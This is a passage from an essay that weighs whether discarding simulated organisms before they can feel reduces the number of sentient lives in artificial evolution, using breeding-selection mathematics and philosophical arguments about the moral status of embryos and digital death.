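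To measure learning speed, Gupta and colleagues traced the ancestry of the 100 best final bodies and recorded how long each generation took to reach a fixed standard, the 75th percentile of the starting population. That time halved within ten generations. In one lineage, the eighth-generation body needed a fifth of the training to match the final score of its first-generation ancestor. The program selected bodies for their final performance, never directly for learning speed. But bodies that used less energy tended to learn faster and perform better in the end, so this selection also favoured fast learners.

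Some of the improvement may come from better bodies rather than faster learning. If a learning curve has the tanh shape that Song and colleagues use, and the standard is fixed at 75% of the original body's performance ceiling, doubling the ceiling cuts the time to reach the standard by 60% with no change in learning speed. If the Baldwin effect is a product of short training, as Song and colleagues argue, it is more relevant to early evaluation, which always scores organisms before they finish training.

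The bodies that evolved in the experiment were more stable and wasted less energy, which probably made the neural network's task easier. Offspring inherited only the body, and every body had a complete network with random connection strengths from its first moment, so the experiment doesn't show that nervous systems form earlier. It also doesn't show anything about sentience.

Evolution can also speed up learning by changing the connection strengths a network starts with. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) selected networks by how well they performed after some training, but passed on only the connection strengths they had before training. After 4,000 generations, the networks needed 148 rounds of training, down from 1,597, to learn the attributes of various plants and animals.

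Their untrained performance did not reveal this, because their error before training had stayed level or risen over the generations. On a pole-balancing task, untrained networks bred the same way kept the pole up for about five steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained networks that had not evolved. A gate that allowed a fixed amount of learning could therefore become unsafe without any visible change in what newborn networks can do.

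### Gates that use a clock and gates that use structure

A time limit can be wrong even when nothing evolves. One example is the five-day limit for zebrafish, which is based on signs of independent feeding. *Dataset on temperature dependency of zebrafish early development* lists these signs, which include a developed gut, an inflated swim bladder and a nearly empty yolk sac. Miller, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature-dependence of early development of zebrafish and the consequences for laboratory use*, raised embryos at 26°C and 28°C. At 26°C, the embryos' hearts started beating four hours later and they hatched eight hours later than at 28°C. By hour 119, they were almost 20 hours behind in using up their yolk.

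Fish raised in cooler water are less developed than their age suggests, so the limit is stricter than necessary. Selection for early competence would make the limit too lenient, because embryos would be more developed at a given age.

A gate based on the embryo's structure rather than its age avoids this problem. In a simulation, the program can search the list of connections for any path from a sensor to a muscle, and for any loop, without sending a signal through the network. This search takes little computation even for large networks.

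The early test still has to check for the right structure. *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* (Aach, Lunshof et al., 2017) discusses this problem for the 14-day rule on human embryos. The paper treats the rule largely as a precaution against pain, since the primitive streak normally appears before any neural tissue. But researchers may soon be able to assemble stem cells into embryo-like tissue that develops neural tissue without ever having a primitive streak, and the rule would never apply to that tissue. The paper recommends basing limits as directly as possible on the features that cause moral concern.

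In a simulation, a gate that checked only for cells labelled "neuron" would have the same flaw, because organisms might evolve to pass signals through skin or muscle cells. A safer gate would check for any path or loop that could carry signals, in any type of cell.

If the program discards every embryo that reaches the gate early, with its neurons already connected at step 40, it favours embryos that connect them later, much as the antibiotic favoured bacteria that stayed dormant longer. Later connection would be welcome, but the same rule also favours embryos whose connections the program fails to detect. Pausing and scoring each embryo at its own gate rewards hidden connections less directly.

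### Body scores and changing tests

Scoring only the body removes the direct reward for early wiring, but an indirect reward can remain. A mutation that speeds up all growth produces a larger body at step 40 and also makes neurons form earlier. The designer can avoid this by comparing bodies at the same stage of construction instead of the same age, or by withholding the simulator's nerve-building rules until after scoring.

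Body scores are also easy to exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to breed creatures that jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by the height gained by the block that started nearest the ground. Creatures evolved with a heavy "head" on a long pole, and they toppled over, swinging the foot of the pole into the air. A score calculated from body measurements alone would probably be even easier to exploit, since the body wouldn't have to do anything.

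Varying the test makes a mutation that exploits one version less useful. Suppose a program has five different early scores and picks one at random for each candidate. A mutation that guarantees a pass on one score and doesn't affect the others raises the chance of passing from 10% to 28%, compared with 100% if there were only one score. Candidates with the mutation are still almost three times as likely to pass, so it spreads, though more slowly, unless it lowers the other scores or harms the adult.

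A designer could also calculate one score that the program never uses for selection. If the scores used for selection keep rising while the unused one stays level, the population is probably exploiting the test. This check doesn't require additional organisms to mature, although the unused score may also be a poor predictor of what the adults will be like.

### Growing some of the rejects

A designer can't tell from the survivors which good candidates the program discarded. Mertan and Cheney could look for them because they had already trained every possible body. They compared each selection in their evolutionary runs with the one the program would have made using the bodies' actual potential. The algorithm whose selections matched best did not find better robots, so an audit of rejected candidates measures only part of what matters.

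Without such a complete record, the designer has to grow a random sample of the rejects, which creates some extra lives. Suppose the program rejects 900 candidates in a generation, and the designer grows 30 of them and finds none good enough to be a parent. The designer can then be 95% confident that at most about 10% of the rejects are good enough, but the program could still be losing almost 90 good candidates. Lowering the limit to 1% takes a sample of about 300, a third of all the rejects.

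Checking whether the score still predicts mature fitness at all requires growing far fewer rejects. If r is 0.3, the 100 survivors should average nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the rejects in mature fitness. Comparing them with 30 rejects grown to maturity would detect that difference about four times in five. Over a run of 2,000 generations, an audit every 50 generations would add 1,200 mature organisms to the 200,000 that mature anyway. An audit every generation would add 60,000.

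Audits that far apart would be too slow to protect the gate, since ten generations were enough in the earlier example to give most embryos connected neurons by the checkpoint. The gate instead relies on searching each embryo's connections for paths and loops, which the program can do at every step of growth because the search creates no additional lives.

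## How many sentient lives early discarding prevents

The third premise is that discarding candidates early lets a program reach the same result with fewer sentient lives. However, even a good early score may save few lives compared with simpler methods. A program can also appear to save many lives when its early score is useless. Animal breeders have already worked out most of the mathematics for testing the premise, because they also want to know how much improvement they get for each animal they raise.

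### Two cuts instead of one

Breeders measure how strongly they select by the selection intensity, i. This is how far the chosen parents exceed the average candidate, in standard deviations. If a trait follows a bell curve and the breeder keeps every candidate above a threshold x, then

i = φ(x) / p

where p is the fraction kept and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at the threshold. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, gives an intensity of 1.755 for the best tenth and 2.665 for the best hundredth. The improvement in the next generation is

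R = h² × i × σ

where σ is the trait's standard deviation and h² its heritability. To keep things simple, suppose at first that mature fitness is fully heritable (h² = 1), so that the offspring inherit all of their parents' advantage.

A program that grows all 1,000 genomes and breeds from the best 10 then gains 2.67 standard deviations of mature fitness in one generation, at a price of 1,000 mature lives. Alternatively, it can keep the top 100 by early score, grow only those, and breed from the best 10 of them. The statistician William Cochran set out the theory of selecting in stages in 1951. A convenient approximation is

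gain ≈ r i₁ + i₂ √(1 − k r²), with k = i₁(i₁ − x₁)

Here i₁ and i₂ are the intensities of the early and mature cuts, and x₁ is the early cut's threshold. The first term is what the early cut adds to mature fitness. The second is what the mature cut adds, reduced a little because the survivors of the early cut vary less than the whole population did.

Both cuts keep the best tenth, so both have a selection intensity of 1.755, x₁ is 1.282 and k is 0.83. If r = 0.3, the early cut adds 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53. The survivors' standard deviation is √(1 − 0.83 × 0.09) = 0.96, so the mature cut adds 1.755 × 0.96 = 1.69, for a total of about 2.2.

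| Method | Mature lives | Gain in standard deviations | Lives per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow all 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.67 | 375 |
| Grow the top 100 by early score, r = 0.6 | 100 | 2.52 | 40 |
| Grow the top 100 by early score, r = 0.3 | 100 | 2.21 | 45 |
| Grow 100 at random (r = 0) | 100 | 1.76 | 57 |
| Grow the top 100 by early score, r = −0.3 | 100 | 1.16 | 86 |

The approximation treats the mature fitness of organisms that survive the early cut as if it still followed a bell curve. This causes an error of only about 0.01 at r = 0.6. At r = 1, the formula gives a gain of 2.48, but the correct value is 2.67, because a perfect early score would lead to the same ten parents as growing every organism to maturity.

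The intensities also assume a very large population of unrelated candidates. The size of the population hardly matters here. The University of New England's *Selection Theory* gives a correction that lowers the intensity for choosing 10 of 100 from 1.755 to 1.730. Relatedness can matter more. If the 1,000 candidates came from ten families of 100, and siblings all got the same early score, keeping the top 100 would mean keeping one whole family. That family's early score would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.755, and all the survivors would be siblings.

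### How much of the saving needs a score

With r = 0.3, early evaluation reduces the number of sentient lives needed for one standard deviation of improvement from 375 to 45. But growing 100 randomly chosen genomes, with no early score, reduces it to 57, so 318 of the 330 lives avoided come from growing fewer organisms.

So the fair comparison for an early score is with random choice. A score with r = 0.3 saves about a fifth of the lives that random choice would still require, and a score with r = 0.6 saves about 30%. The lower figure is probably more realistic for now, since the test of robot bodies moved in a fixed rhythm gave a correlation of 0.355. A designer who compares a score only with growing every organism could even adopt one that is worse than random choice. A score with r = −0.3 requires 86 lives, which is less than a quarter of the original 375 but more than random choice would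 require.

Random choice does so well because harsh selection has diminishing returns. When a program breeds from the best 10 of N organisms, each standard deviation of improvement requires N / i lives, which equals 10 / φ(x), where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at the selection cutoff. The curve is highest at the mean, so breeding from the best half requires the fewest lives per standard deviation. Growing 20 random genomes and breeding from the best 10 requires 25, fewer than any method in the table, but it takes more than three times as many generations as growing all 1,000.

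An early score helps more when selection among mature organisms is this lenient. Suppose the program generates 200 genomes, grows the top 20 by early score and breeds from the best 10 of those. With r = 0.3, the gain is 1.29, and the number of lives per unit of gain falls from 25 to about 15.

Early discarding is also more valuable to someone who can't run extra generations. If the program chose at random which organisms to grow, it would have to grow about 290 instead of 100 to match the gain of 2.2 in a single generation, and about 660 to match the gain at r = 0.6.

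In the extreme case, a program could let no organisms mature and breed directly from the 10 genomes out of 1,000 with the highest early scores. The gain would be 0.8 standard deviations if r = 0.3 and 1.6 if r = 0.6. This can't go on for long without some mature organisms to recalibrate the score. Letting none mature also removes the only check on mutations that raise the early score but ruin the adult.

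### When mature fitness depends on luck

The assumption of full heritability turns out to be unfavourable to early evaluation. To see why, it helps to treat early score and mature fitness as two separate traits. The geneticist Douglas Falconer worked out what happens to one trait when breeders select on another. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the result:

correlated response = i × hₓ × h_y × r_A × σ_y

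Here x is the early score and y is mature fitness. The terms hₓ and h_y are the square roots of their heritabilities, and r_A is the correlation between the two traits' genetic values.

The ordinary correlation between two traits can be misleading here. In an example from Walsh, parents selected for one trait exceed the average by 10 units in that trait and by 5 in another, whose heritability is 0.3. Their offspring may gain, lose or stay the same in the second trait, depending on the additive genetic correlation, r_A, so we can't predict a gain of 1.5 units just by multiplying 0.3 by 5. For instance, breeding from chicks that are heavy only because of good territory won't improve the next generation.

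A score computed from the genome avoids this problem, since the same genome always gets the same score (hₓ = 1). Unlike a mature test, it is also unaffected by luck. Suppose luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in mature fitness, so h² = 0.25, and the genome score has a genetic correlation of 0.6 with mature fitness. Then r is 0.6 × √0.25 = 0.3, as before.

| Method | Gain in standard deviations | Lives per standard deviation |
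|---|---|---|
| Grow all 1,000, breed from the best 10 | 0.67 | 1,500 |
| Grow 100 at random, breed from the best 10 | 0.44 | 228 |
| Grow the top 100 by genome score, breed from the best 10 | 0.85 | 118 |

The early score now halves the number of lives compared with random choice, and the program improves faster than if it had grown every organism and judged them only as adults. It could improve faster still by growing every organism and using both the early score and the adult evaluation. A genome score of a given genetic accuracy is therefore much more useful in a shared world with many rivals and accidents than on a fixed task.

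### Over many generations

The number of mature lives in a run is the number per generation multiplied by the number of generations. A program that grows 100 organisms per generation instead of 1,000 therefore produces fewer mature lives unless it needs at least ten times as many generations. For a run that would have taken 2,000 generations, the break-even point is 20,000.

On the one-generation figures, even the misleading score would take only about 2.3 times as many generations as growing everyone, well within that generous margin. But those figures describe selection among differences the population already has, which eventually run out. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* cites Falconer's review of experiments on mice and fruit flies, which suggests that selected populations keep responding for some 20 or 30 generations, so a much longer run would depend on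 new mutations.

When a program must wait for rare mutations, however, growing fewer organisms per generation saves no lives. Suppose one genome in 1,000 carries a new mutation that raises mature fitness by one standard deviation. On average, a program that grows all 1,000 organisms in each generation will grow one carrier per generation, and a program that grows 100 at random will grow one every ten generations. Both programs create an average of 1,000 lives for each carrier.

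An early score still helps if it reflects the new mutation as accurately as it reflects older differences. With r = 0.3, the mutation raises the early score by 0.3 standard deviations on average, which gives its carrier a 16% chance of scoring in the top tenth instead of 10%. The number of sentient lives needed falls to about 610, or to about 400 with r = 0.6. A genome score fitted to earlier organisms may not register the new mutation at all, in which case it does no better than chance.

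Early evaluation can discard a mutation that makes a better adult from a worse-looking embryo. If the mutation lowers the early score by one standard deviation, its carrier has only a 1.1% chance of surviving the early cut. The program would need 89 generations, and nearly 8,900 lives, to grow one carrier to adulthood. A search that depends on a few such mutations could require more lives with early evaluation than without it, even if the early score correlates fairly well with mature fitness overall.

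Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, tested early discarding over whole searches, using an artificial predictor whose accuracy they could set. The candidates were solutions to six standard mathematical problems, each with 10 or 30 variables. In every generation, the program bred 40 offspring, predicted whether each was better than its parent, and tested only those it expected to be better. The predictor looked up the true answer and reversed it with a fixed probability. Each search ended after 2,000 real tests, not counting the look-ups, and the researchers ran 21 trials per problem.

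At 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance, the search did about as well as one that tested every offspring, given the same number of tests. Random discarding therefore neither helped nor hurt, as in the example of the rare mutation. The search performed better as accuracy rose.

An early score with r = 0.3 would identify the better of two randomly chosen candidates about 60% of the time, and one with r = 0.6 about 70%. If one offspring in ten improves on its parent, a program needs ten full tests per improvement when the early score is 50% accurate, seven at 60% and about five at 70%.

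Hanawa and colleagues also tried breeding for 30 generations on predictions alone and then testing a single candidate. This did better than the other strategies over a broad range of prediction accuracies, though not at the highest or lowest. If this worked for simulated organisms, a program would need to run very few of them to maturity. However, the experiment overstates how well the strategy would work, because its artificial predictor made mistakes at random, and random mistakes tend to cancel over 30 generations. A real score would make the same mistake every time, so selection would favor organisms that the score overrates.

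Early selection can also slow a search by reducing genetic variety. More accurate selection brings more improvement but also more inbreeding and a faster loss of genetic variance, according to the University of New England's *Response to selection*. This is partly because close relatives tend to get similar scores and survive together.

*Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* (Hill and Rasbash, 1986) shows how the number of parents limits total improvement. When that number is small, a population can eventually gain about 2N times what it gains in the first generation, where N is the effective population size, roughly the number of parents if they contribute equally. Breeding from the best 10 of 100 gains 1.76 standard deviations in the first generation and at most about 20 times that in total. Breeding from the best 50 gains only 0.80 in the first generation, but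 its limit is about 100 times that, more than twice the limit for 10 parents.

This advantage is limited, because a population can't gain more once every useful gene has spread to all its members. In an example from Hill and Rasbash with 200 genes, 50 parents are enough to reach that limit, a gain of about eight standard deviations. Their model leaves out new mutations. In a long run, it is probably better to keep more parents than the one-generation figures imply, and to limit how many survivors of the early cut can come from one family.

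### What happens to the saved computing

Everything so far assumes that the designer runs the same search with fewer lives. But the designer may use the saved computing for more simulation, as engineers often do with ordinary early stopping.

Suppose that growing a genome to the early stage takes 1% of the computing of a mature life. A generation of 1,000 candidates, of which 100 mature, then takes as much computing as 110 mature lives instead of 1,000, so the computing once needed for one run is enough for nine. Nine runs contain 900 mature lives per generation, almost as many as one run without early discarding. If the early stage took 10% of the computing, there would be enough for only five runs, with 500 mature lives per generation. The more computing the early stage takes, the fewer mature lives the extra runs can add back.

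Economists call this a rebound effect. In the classic case, William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that a direct rebound requires improving efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people want a lot more of something when it gets cheaper, and that computing has consistently met both conditions.

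The evidence from data centres is mixed. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that their workload rose by 340% while their energy use rose by 20% to 70%, so each unit of work took 61% to 73% less energy. These figures don't show how much of the extra work happened because of efficiency gains. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes a more direct case, in which Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising because these gains had encouraged new uses.

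If the number of simulations grew 4.4-fold, as that workload did, while each contained a tenth as many lives, the total number of lives would still fall by more than half, so the rebound would be only partial. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses cheap machine evaluation, warns against treating Jevons's observation as a law, because the outcome also depends on constraints that efficiency doesn't reduce. For a simulation, one such constraint is the time researchers need to study the results. Demand may also level off, because each further run adds less precision than the last.

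The effect is worst when early evaluation makes feasible a simulation that nobody would otherwise have run. The 100 mature lives per generation should then be compared with none. A designer can guard against all of this by setting a limit on mature lives in advance, alongside the limit on computing, but competitors who learn the method from the designer aren't bound by it.

### Longer lives and gentler tests

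Early evaluation may reduce the total amount of experience by a smaller proportion than the number of lives, because the organisms selected by a good early score tend to be those that would live longest.

Suppose each organism is tested until it fails, and that of 1,000 candidates, 900 would last 10 minutes and 100 would last 100 minutes. Growing them all would produce 19,000 minutes of experience. Using a perfect early score to keep only the 100 long-lived organisms would cut the number of lives by 90% but cut experience by only 47%, to 10,000 minutes. Growing 100 candidates chosen at random would produce about 1,900 minutes.

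Longer lives aren't necessarily worse, since an organism that finds food and avoids injury may fare better than one that starves in ten minutes. Early discarding could therefore reduce suffering more than it reduces experience. But a highly fit organism may still fare badly, because constant hunger may be what makes it a good forager. If a run lasts for a fixed number of generations, a more efficient search may also produce complex nervous systems sooner, so that more of the run involves organisms that can suffer.

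A designer can also try to improve the survivors' lives by testing them in mild conditions. Breeders face a similar choice of conditions, and *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* examines whether they should select animals in a good environment, where the desired trait shows most clearly, or in the one the improved breed will live in. Falconer's theory treats performance in two environments as two correlated traits and favours selecting in the conditions the breed will live in, although the paper notes that an earlier experiment with mice did not fully support this.

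By the formula for correlated response, if the heritabilities are equal and the genetic correlation between the two environments is 0.8, selecting in the mild environment improves performance in the harsh one by 80% as much as selecting in the harsh one directly. Achieving the same improvement would take 25% more generations. Using the mild environment could well be worthwhile if the harsh test is painful, even though the extra generations increase the number of lives.

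### Searching for a design and studying nature

Saad distinguishes simulations by their purpose, technology, complexity and whether they contain conscious minds. For early evaluation, purpose is decisive. An engineer who wants a walking robot or a capable artificial mind cares about the final design, so any method that finds an equally good one will do, whether the rejected candidates starved, lost a contest or never grew.

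A biologist who simulates evolution to learn how it works is in a different position, because the deaths are part of the data. Suppose each female in a simulated species of fish lays 200 eggs, and predators, hunger and disease leave two survivors on average. A program could discard the 180 eggs with the lowest early scores before any can feel. The number of adults could stay the same, but young fish would face much less danger, so mutations that spoil their camouflage or slow their escape would spread more easily. The predators would also have a tenth as much to eat. After a few hundred generations, the biologist would be studying how fish evolve when an outside breeder protects them.

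Discarding at random avoids imposing the designer's idea of a good embryo, but it still disturbs the result if it leaves fewer adults, because chance has more influence in small populations. Hill and Rasbash use a formula for the probability that a gene takes over a population. It can be applied to a new mutation that gives animals with two copies a 1% advantage over those with none. Among 1,000 breeding adults, this mutation is 20 times as likely to take over as one with no effect, but among 100 it is only 2.3 times as likely. A researcher who kept 100 adults instead of 1,000 would greatly overestimate how much evolution depends on luck in the population being modelled.

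Some scientific questions can still be answered when organisms are discarded early. If a researcher only wants to know how a fixed set of genomes would turn out, and the organisms don't interact, growing a random sample is enough. The sample can favour high scorers if the researcher weights the results. For example, if the program grows all of the top 100 and a random 30 of the other 900, the researcher can count each of the 30 as 30 organisms in the averages. But weighting can't replace the prey that predators would have eaten, or the later generations that would have descended from the discarded eggs.

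Stand-ins may help when a study depends on the interactions between organisms but not on the inner lives of all of them. A simulation of how predators evolve could replace most of their prey with objects that move and can be eaten but have no nervous system. The predators would still have food, and the simulation would create fewer prey that could be sentient. This fails if the researcher wants to see predator and prey evolve in response to each other, because the stand-ins can't evolve new ways to escape unless the program gives them something like a nervous system.

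The same difficulty arises on the largest scale in Drescher's high-end case, where the simulator wants to study evolution itself. Early evaluation would prevent many of the lives, but it would also remove much of what the simulator was trying to observe.

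## Whether discarding an early-stage organism wrongs it

The fourth premise is that discarding a candidate early does it no wrong, or less wrong than growing it would. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about human embryos. According to Suffield's doctoral thesis (2020), most of that literature finds no grounds for moral status before sentience. Suffield disagrees, arguing that four criteria together give even pre-sentient embryos a minimal moral status.

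### The sentientist argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status as mattering for one's own sake, in such a way that one can be wronged. According to *Moral status*, a being has this status only if it has interests and other people's obligations to it are based on those interests. Burning a rare book may be bad, but it doesn't wrong the book, because books, like cars and paintings, have no interests.

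Sentientists hold that only sentient beings have interests. Applied to early evaluation, their argument has four steps:

1. Discarding an organism wrongs it only if this sets back the organism's interests.
2. An organism has interests only if its life can go well or badly from its own point of view.
3. The life of an organism that has never felt anything, and can't yet, doesn't go well or badly from its own point of view.
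4. So discarding an organism at that stage doesn't wrong it.

The second step is the most controversial. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) reports wide agreement that a capacity for states such as pain is sufficient for moral status, but the sentientist argument works only if that capacity is also necessary. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel describe a counterexample from the philosopher David Chalmers, a being like Spock from *Star Trek* who perceives and reasons consciously but never feels pleasure or pain. It seems wrong to treat him as a mere object. Early evaluation can avoid this difficulty because an embryo with no signals in its nervous system presumably has no experiences at all.

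Discarding an embryo leaves no adult who could have a complaint, but the argument doesn't permit doing just anything to an embryo. If a designer altered one so that the adult would be in constant pain, that adult would have a complaint, even though the embryo felt nothing at the time.

### The loss of a valuable future

In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Marquis (1989) argues that killing an adult human is wrong because the victim loses a valuable future, meaning the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have followed. A typical human fetus also has such a future, so he concludes that killing it is seriously wrong for the same reason, whether or not it can feel. Marquis allows that extraterrestrials and perhaps some other mammals could have such a future. A simulated organism could in principle have one too, though a simulated worm probably would not.

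The philosopher Paul Bassen argued that an embryo can't be a victim because it isn't sentient, and compared it to plants and permanently unconscious people. Marquis replies that plants and permanently unconscious people have no valuable future to lose. Someone who would recover after a month of unconsciousness does have one, and killing them during that month would clearly make them a victim.

Killing a person may be wrong because it cuts short a life that someone is already living, whereas an embryo has not yet had a mental life. Marquis rejects this account by comparing patients with different recent pasts, such as pain, a coma or a happy life. Whether it would be wrong to kill them seems to depend only on their futures. But all these patients have been conscious at some time, so the comparison can't show whether a future matters to something that has never been conscious. Lovering denies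 that destroying a human embryo is on a par with killing an infant, a temporarily comatose person or an adult.

### Which early stages have a future to lose

Marquis's account applies only if something exists that loses a future, and he relies on this to avoid condemning contraception. Before conception there are an egg and hundreds of millions of sperm but no actual combination of the two, so he finds no particular thing that contraception deprives of a future.

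A simulated genome is one complete string, and under fixed growth rules and conditions it would produce one particular kind of organism. But a program could build that organism once, ten times or never, so it is unclear how many futures are lost when someone deletes the string. Marquis rejects the idea that contraception deprives the egg and the sperm separately, because that would count two lost futures instead of one. Peter McInerney, in a reply to Marquis, points out that a human cell that might be stimulated to grow into a clone doesn't have a personal future now, and he thinks the same is true of a fetus. A genome in memory seems much like that cell.

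A paused embryo is a stronger candidate, since it is a particular, partly built body. If the adult is essentially a mind, it doesn't exist until the nervous system starts working, so the adult's future doesn't belong to the embryo. If the adult is essentially a body, the embryo is the same organism at a younger age and does have a future to lose. An embryo that is still growing has the same claim as a paused one, because pausing it for a second before deleting it can hardly make the deletion acceptable.

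In *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception*, Norcross (1990) argues that Marquis can't exempt contraception so easily. In one of Norcross's examples, two prisoners are about to be gassed, and a computer will choose one at random to spare. An official unplugs it and both die. There is no fact about which prisoner would have lived, yet the official has done something as bad as killing one person. So a designer who accepted Marquis's argument couldn't escape it by choosing at random which embryos to discard.

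Norcross considers whether it matters morally that an embryo already exists. Destroying an embryo deprives it of its future, whereas contraception prevents a thing with a future from arising. Norcross sees no more moral significance in this distinction than in the one between sentient and pre-sentient things. If both actions are wrong, then generating 1,000 genomes when a program could have generated 2,000 is something like killing 1,000 organisms, which is very hard to believe. If a line has to be drawn, sentience is at least as good a place for it as the beginning of growth.

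Some people instead base an embryo's status on its potential to become a being with full moral standing. The London Review of Books' *Abortion and Moral Theory* raises the standard objection that eggs and sperm have this potential too. Marquis's argument doesn't rely on potential persons, so this objection doesn't refute it.

### When the future would be mostly suffering

On Marquis's account, killing someone who wishes to die and whose future holds only pain and despair does not deprive them of anything valuable. He presumes that human infants have good futures, but that presumption is not justified for simulated organisms, most of which will starve or be eaten.

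Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidates would have bad lives, each with a value of −1, and 100 would have good lives worth +5. An imperfect early score discards 900 candidates, 70 of which would have had good lives. The average value of the discarded futures is

(70 × 5 − 830 × 1) / 900 = −0.53

So discarding spares a typical candidate a bad life, although it deprives 70 of them of a good one. The average would become positive only if a good life were about 12 times as good as a bad life is bad. In a gentler simulation, more of the discarded candidates would have had good lives. Marquis's argument therefore counts most strongly against early evaluation in simulations with the least suffering to prevent.

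People disagree about whether wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. *Most animals have bad lives* describes a mathematical model by Ng in which they do, and a corrected version by Zach Groff in which the result depends on the assumptions. The paper gives such models little weight compared with looking directly at what happens to animals, such as a young one that starves after a week. A designer can examine simulated lives in the same way, and should do so before assuming that the discarded organisms would have had bad lives. Their early scores don't help, because they predict fitness rather than happiness.

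### Whether life without sentience has moral standing

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel urge researchers not to assume that consciousness determines what they owe to artificial life. Sunlight and water seem good for a plant even if it feels nothing, and a growing organism can succeed or fail at growing. They also imagine people discovering microbes on another planet. People kill bacteria with antibiotics without worrying about it, but they would hardly destroy the alien microbes so casually. They might want to protect the microbes only for their scientific value. But if the reason is that destroying them would remove something unique, complex and remarkable from the universe, some artificial life could deserve protection too.

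Uniqueness is a weak reason to keep most discarded candidates, because hundreds of slightly mutated copies of 50 parents are hardly unique. A designer can also preserve a remarkable one by saving its genome. Uniqueness would be a better reason not to delete an entire evolved ecosystem.

*A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* (Thiel, Bergmann and Grey, 2003) reports several arguments for the moral standing of non-sentient nature without endorsing them. The philosopher Andrew Brennan, for example, argues that natural objects have moral standing because, unlike artefacts, they have no intrinsic function. He concedes that some artefacts might develop in ways that put them in the same category as natural things. By that standard, a genome bred to make a robot walk would probably have no standing, while one that evolved in an open-ended world might have some.

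A genome stored on a disk may not even be alive, since it doesn't execute anything. *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (2023) suggests that an organism, biological or digital, can count as alive if it works like a machine that executes self-modifying code and can reproduce itself.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest considering a gradual theory, in which moral consideration comes in degrees. An embryo might then have a slight claim to continue growing, much weaker than a sentient adult's claim not to suffer. The weaker form of the fourth premise fits this theory well when the adult's life would be painful. If that life would be good, the designer needs another justification for discarding the embryo, such as the suffering that other candidates would avoid.

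### What creators owe

The special obligations that Witkowski and Schwitzgebel describe arise partly because creations depend on their creators and never agreed to be vulnerable. But creators have these obligations only to beings that already have moral standing. Making an embryo could strengthen a designer's obligations to it, but wouldn't give the embryo a claim it otherwise lacked.

The obligations are clearer for organisms that mature. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine someone who builds a robot with a human-like mind, then kills it to save $10 a month for a magazine subscription. The owner tells the robot to be grateful for the time it had. They compare this to parents who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday so that they can afford a boat. The parents aren't excused by the fact that they would never have had him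 if they had expected to keep paying.

Neither case is much like early discarding, because the robot and the boy already have lives they expect to continue. But the reply does apply to the survivors. A designer can't excuse an adult organism's misery by saying it was lucky to be grown at all. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that anyone who runs a simulated world has godlike power over its inhabitants, and probably a god's duty to prevent their needless suffering. That duty might include giving them a higher basic level of happiness.

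Thiel and colleagues find a similar duty in the Book of Job, *Paradise Lost* and *Frankenstein*, in which creatures challenge the creators who made them suffer. Under this duty, anyone who creates sentient beings must avoid or at least minimise their suffering. Early evaluation is one way to carry it out, though it doesn't make the survivors better off.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also recommend two policies for designers. The first, which Schwitzgebel and Garza proposed in 2015, is to avoid creating AIs when it is unclear whether they deserve consideration similar to that of human beings. Early evaluation reduces the number of such AIs but doesn't satisfy the policy if any survivors have this unclear status. The second is to design artificial systems so that people's emotional reactions match the systems' moral status. If a program drew its embryos as big-eyed babies, discarding them would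 look cruel even when it was harmless. Showing adults only as points on a graph would make any suffering easy to overlook.

### A genome that can be restarted at any time

Suppose the program saves each rejected genome instead of deleting it. Anyone could then grow the organism at any later time. Has the program killed the organism, paused it or never started it?

Gershenson (2018), in *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, describes death as the irreversible end of the process of living. By that definition, a genome that nobody has grown isn't dead, because the process never started. The answer is different once growth has begun:

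| What the program does | What has happened to the organism |
|---|---|
| Saves a genome without growing it | It has never begun |
| Stops an embryo and saves its exact state | It is paused |
| Deletes an embryo but keeps the genome, and growth follows fixed rules | The program can regrow it exactly, so it has lost only progress |
| Deletes an embryo but keeps the genome, and growth is partly random | This embryo is gone, but the genome can produce similar ones |
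| Deletes an embryo and every copy of the genome | It has ended, unless the same genome happens to arise again |
| Deletes a sentient adult but keeps the genome | Everything it learned is gone, which is close to killing it |

Gershenson also lists narrower definitions of death. If life is computation, for instance, death might be the halting of that computation. A paused embryo would then be dead until someone resumed it, which seems a good reason to require that death be irreversible. But irreversibility is hard to apply to digital organisms. Gershenson asks whether a living system has died if someone can create another with the same organisation.

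*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* suggests that death could become a matter of degree. In its example, an artificial person called Shriya dies in a parachuting accident, and a new Shriya starts up from a copy made five months earlier, without the memories of those five months. If the last copy had been made when she was five years old, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death. If we judge death by the experience lost, deleting a pre-sentient embryo and keeping its genome isn't even a small death, because the embryo has no memories to lose.

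Deleting the last copy of the genome is more final, but it isn't clear who would be worse off. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that deleting one of several copies of an emulated human brain is at worst like damaging property, but that deleting the last should count as murder because society loses an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experiences. A genome that has never been grown contains no experiences, and a failed mutant's genome probably contains little knowledge that anyone would miss.

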